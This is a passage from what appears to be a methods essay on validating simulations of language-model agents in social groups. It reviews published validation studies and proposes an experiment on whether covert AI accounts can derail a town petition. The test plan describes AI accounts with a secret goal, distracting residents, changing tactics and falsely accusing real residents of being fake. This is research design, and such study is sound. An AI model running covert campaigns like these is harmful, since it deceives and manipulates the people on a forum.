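Suppose the town's forum records show that the parking campaign cut the share of residents attending to the dam to 60%. All three return rules from the attention game can reproduce this figure if the researcher picks a suitable rate. In the table, the campaign distracts a fifth of attentive residents per round (d = 0.2).

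| How distracted people return | Rate chosen to fit | Attention during the campaign | With a campaign twice as strong | Five rounds after a campaign that left 5% attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On their own | 0.30 | 60% | 43% | 84% |
| Through one other person | 0.50 | 60% | 20% | 31% |
| After reminders from two people | 0.83 | 60% | 0% | 6% |

Researchers can't tell from the match at 60% which rule is right. The rules give completely different predictions for a stronger campaign and for recovery, so a researcher with data on either could reject at least one rule.

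Pattern-oriented modelling, which Grimm and other ecologists developed, turns this into a method. Researchers collect several patterns at different levels, such as how individuals behave, how the group changes over time and how outcomes vary between groups. Each may be weak evidence alone. They set some patterns aside, program rival rules, discard the rules that fail to reproduce the other patterns, and test the remaining rules against the patterns they set aside. For the town, they might fit the model to the daily share of posts about the dam, then test it on how quickly the topic comes back after a one-day distraction and whether frequent readers sign earlier than occasional ones.

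Researchers often check whether a simulation produces echo chambers, in which people mostly hear from those who already agree with them. Several of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed count this as support for the simulation. Yet echo chambers can arise because people choose similar friends, imitate their friends or unfollow opponents, or because an algorithm sorts them. If a researcher considers ten rival models equally likely and nine of them produce echo chambers, finding echo chambers raises the probability of each of those nine from 10% to only 11%. Three patterns that each rule out half of the remaining models would leave about one.

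The match may be even weaker evidence when the agents are language models, because the pattern may come from the model's training data. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage.

Ye and colleagues add that a stable overall pattern can hide an unstable process. In their example, an echo chamber appears in every run, but many agents end up in a different cluster each time. The clusters are then poor evidence about why a particular group of people separates from others, and a moderator who used the model to decide whose feeds to change could target the wrong users.

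### What researchers have checked in practice

Larooij and Törnberg searched the literature in March 2025 and found 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact to simulate human behaviour. They classified how each study supported its claim to realism. Some studies had more than one main method.

| Main method of validation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Resemblance to a well-known social pattern | 14 |
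| Judgement by researchers, paid raters or language models | 12 |
| Comparison with data from people | 12 |
| Comparison with an earlier model | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 |

Fifteen of the 35 studies relied only on subjective assessments, such as whether a conversation seemed believable. Some of these used a language model as the judge, which is circular when the same kind of model wrote the conversation. Roughly half of the 35 made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress over older agent-based models.

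Even those comparisons often didn't test the behaviour the simulation was meant to explain. Checking that posts read like real tweets gives little support to a simulation of how a platform's algorithm affects what people share, because a model can write convincing tweets and still share them for reasons no person would. The agents' sharing should be compared with people's sharing. When researchers did compare behaviour, they found differences. One simulation reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, where an early like or dislike influences later ones, but the effect was stronger in the agents than in people.

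Most of the studies also reported a single run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg give an example with 100 agents that costs $5 per run with a very cheap model and $100 with a better one, at June 2025 prices. Testing ten values each of two parameters, with ten repetitions of each combination, takes 1,000 runs. They estimate that this would cost half a million dollars with the better model, but by their own figures it is $100,000, which is still too much for many research groups.

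Their preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), covers the same 35 studies, so it isn't independent confirmation. It argues that language models will worsen the old problems of agent-based modelling, while the published version says they may.

The review is limited because one person did all the classifying and the search predates most of the language-model studies described here. Some practices have improved since then. IO Factory, for example, uses matched pairs of runs.

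Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations seem unable to contribute theoretical insights or empirical findings, though they consider them useful for exploring early ideas. This conclusion is too broad for a study of AI agents themselves. Orlando and colleagues' campaign agents came up with tactics for boosting one another's posts, and we don't have to compare the agents with people to accept that finding about them. The conclusion is much fairer when applied to the simulated public that those agents campaigned to.

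### Predicting people and predicting groups

Anthis and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, they define such simulations as using language models to generate accurate, verifiable data that researchers can treat as if it came from human subjects. Their position is about how people could develop simulations that meet this definition, so the shortcomings of current simulations do not refute it.

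The evidence about individuals is encouraging. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate responses to 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, and its results correlated with the human results at about 0.9. Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents reproduced those people's answers to a large social survey about 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later.

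These results support using language models to pilot a survey, but they are weaker evidence about how groups behave. Larooij and Törnberg left Park and colleagues' study out of their review because its agents do not influence one another. A high correlation can also hide errors that matter once agents interact. If a model predicted exactly twice the true effect in every experiment, the correlation would still be 1. Even a small error in one agent can change what the whole group does, as in the earlier example of the spreading app.

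Agents can also be too capable. *GABM Validity* raises the question of how researchers can know that an agent doesn't default to superhuman abilities. Ruth, the simulated baker, might explain dam engineering to her neighbours better than any real baker could, which would make the majority look harder to fool.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested how much researchers must know about individual agents to predict how a group of them will behave. They put 1,000 agents on a network and gave some of them a political post to share. Each of the other agents saw how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, then decided whether to reshare it. It decided again whenever that number rose. All the agents used Mistral 7B, a small, openly available model.

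Before predicting anything, Baumann and Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares when m of the k accounts it follows have done so. They asked the model 200 times for each combination. Because an agent gets a new chance to share each time another contact does, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

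For instance, if the first three chances are 10%, 20% and 30%, F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Using F in an existing theory of cascades gave good predictions of how far each post spread and how many initial sharers it needed to take off.

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the match is not very surprising. The agents have no memory and see only the post and two numbers, so the measurements describe them completely. The failure of simpler measurements is more informative. An agent with 2 of its 10 contacts sharing almost never shared, while one with 20 of 100 shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that used one average response for every agent were wrong, most of all on networks where a few agents had very many contacts. On those networks, the predicted share of the population reached was off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average.

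No general correction would have fixed this, because the direction of the error depended on the post. On the sparsest network, predictions based on the average response were too high for three posts, but too low for a post about gun rights, by up to half the population. Agents who saw one of three contacts share the gun post shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

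The study used one model, one prompt and four posts, and compared its predictions with simulated populations, not with people. Its lesson for calibration should still apply elsewhere. Evidence that an agent with ten contacts responds like a person with ten contacts does not validate an agent with a hundred. The effect of having more contacts may also differ between agents and people. As their number of contacts grew, the agents needed a smaller fraction of them to share a post before sharing it themselves, whereas earlier research that Baumann and Starnini cite found no such dependence among Skype users. On Twitter, well-connected users were less likely to share any given message. Full measurement also requires many queries, about two million per post in this study.

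### What makes a simulated agent an AI?

A simulation can reproduce human behaviour well and still fail to support a claim about AI if nothing in it represents AI. This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether what a study models corresponds to the concept in the claim.

In *Do AI agents trump human agency?*, Monasterio Astobiza (2025) simulated four types of agent. Cooperators sustain the group, defectors pursue their own gain, super-reciprocators amplify cooperation, and free riders exploit others' efforts. According to the abstract, cooperation emerged and lasted only when resources were above a critical level. Sparse populations reached strong consensus, while dense ones fragmented. A measure called alignment stayed between 0.28 and 0.37.

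Monasterio Astobiza draws a much wider conclusion in *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, his own account of the study. He describes a pattern suggesting that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents become better at alignment and optimisation.

Based on the abstract and this account, the model does not seem able to show that AI reduces human agency. Its four types are ways of treating other members of a group, and all of them could exist without AI, for example in a village of herders sharing a pasture. None of the types represents people whom AI might displace, so the model has no variable for human agency. The account supports the wider claim with a separate case, the use of language models to screen job applicants, which may be a good example but does not come from the simulation.

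The word "alignment" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In the simulation, it is a measure of how closely agents' behaviour converges. In debates about AI, it usually means that a system does what people want, which doesn't require everyone to behave alike. The account switches from the first meaning to the second in its discussion of whether the pursuit of aligned AI might suppress diversity.

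The two descriptions also differ on the size of the study. The abstract gives 157,097 iterations, while the account gives 157,000 agents. An ODD description would list the number of iterations and the number of agents separately. Unlike the account, the abstract warns readers not to mistake the agents' rule-following for genuine intelligence.

In Hintze's (2024) model of public goods games, the label means a little more. In one scenario, an institution requires AI agents always to cooperate. In another, players control how likely their AI agents are to cooperate, and in a third, the agents copy the players. Only copying made cooperation easier to achieve. Mandatory cooperation does set AI agents apart from people, who can disobey an institution's rules, but copying is less distinctive because many people imitate their neighbours.

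People may treat an agent much the same whether or not it is called an AI. In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied mixed groups of people and AI agents and concluded, in the subtitle, that "behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation". If this holds more widely, a simulation needs agents that behave like real AI systems to represent AI accurately.

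A simple way to check whether a model represents anything specific to AI is to delete the word "AI" from its description and see whether the program would need to change. The program for the committed agents in the naming game would not, so a 10% threshold applies as much to human zealots as to bots. A model of an AI swarm should include the features that Schroeder and colleagues use to define one, such as quick adaptation. Researchers can measure these features in existing systems, for instance by recording how long an agent takes to change tactics after a ban.

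Simulations with language-model agents do better on this point, but mostly for the minority, the covert accounts. A covert account run by a language model is a real example of what is under study, at least if the model and its instructions resemble what an operator would use, while a resident run by the same model only stands in for a person.

### A test plan for the 5% claim

The plan below would test, first in simulation and then with people, a claim that AI agents making up 5% of a group can redirect a majority. Each group has 40 accounts on a mock forum, with 38 residents and 2 minority accounts (5%). The group has an hour to collect 23 signatures for the dam repair, about the same proportion as 600 out of 1,000. If it succeeds, every resident earns a bonus. Signing takes a few minutes of work, and the forum also carries other local topics.

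The researchers publish the outcomes and the threshold before the first run. The main outcome is the share of residents who sign, and the second is attention, measured as the share of opened posts that are about the dam. "Redirect" means the AI minority lowers signing by at least 10 percentage points more than an honest minority does, and lowers attention too. The second condition matters because signatures could also fall if the accounts persuaded residents that the dam was safe, which would be a different kind of influence.

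**Comparison groups.** Five conditions use the same forum and the same rules for residents. In the four conditions with a minority, its two accounts are allowed to post equally often.

| Condition | What comparing it with the AI minority reveals |
|---|---|
| AI minority with the secret goal of stopping the petition | (the condition under test) |
| Honest minority: the same AI model, openly interested in parking | Whether secret strategy does more than sincere talk about another subject |
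| Random noise: as many posts, on random topics | Whether strategy does more than clutter |
| Human adversaries: two people paid to stop the petition | Whether AI does better than people with the same goal |
| No minority | How much the minority changes overall |

The equal limit on posts removes what may be AI's main advantage, the ability to produce many posts with little effort. If the AI minority does no better than the human adversaries, a follow-up should lift the limit for both before anyone concludes that AI makes no difference.

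Residents in the majority can adapt by ignoring an account, checking it, or warning others. Checks are sometimes wrong, and they take time that residents could spend signing. The minority can change tactics in response and can accuse real residents of being fake.

The researchers calibrate the simulated residents' behaviour with a pilot study of people. They measure how likely a person is to open a post about the dam, return to the topic or sign, and they do so at several numbers of contacts, as Baumann and Starnini's results suggest. They fit the simulation to half of the pilot groups and check it on the rest, using patterns left out of the fitting, such as how many groups recover after losing interest. They also repeat the runs with different return rules, persona formats and models, and vary the parameters by the methods described earlier.

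The researchers then publish a prediction for the human experiment, with a range. If two return rules survived the calibration and lead to different predictions, the range has to cover both. The researchers also publish two simple forecasts for comparison, one of no effect and one that repeats the average effect seen in the pilot, because the simulation adds nothing if its prediction is no more accurate than these.

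The human experiment would need 7,600 residents to fill forty groups in each of the five conditions, about half the number who took part in the chatbot experiments on petition signing. Participants would consent in advance and learn that some accounts may not be what they seem. That warning could make them more suspicious, so it needs to be the same in every condition.

If the share of residents who sign typically varies between groups by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the 95% margin of error on a difference between two conditions is

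1.96 × 10 × √(2/40) ≈ 4.4 points

If the AI minority lowers signing by 5 points more than the honest minority does, with a range of about 1 to 9 points, the claim fails, although the effect is probably real. A difference of 15 points, with a range of about 11 to 19, would support the claim if attention also fell. A difference of 10 would be inconclusive, and the researchers would need to run more groups. The claim would also fail if random noise did as much damage as the AI minority, because the damage could then be explained by clutter rather than strategy. If human adversaries did as well as the AI, the researchers could still say that a 5% minority can redirect a majority, but not that AI gives the minority an advantage.

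The simulation is judged separately from the claim about AI agents. If it forecast a difference of 4 points and the experiment found 5, the claim would fail but the simulation would pass. That would be some reason to trust the simulation for groups of 40 people over the course of an hour, and the next test could use a larger group or a longer deadline.
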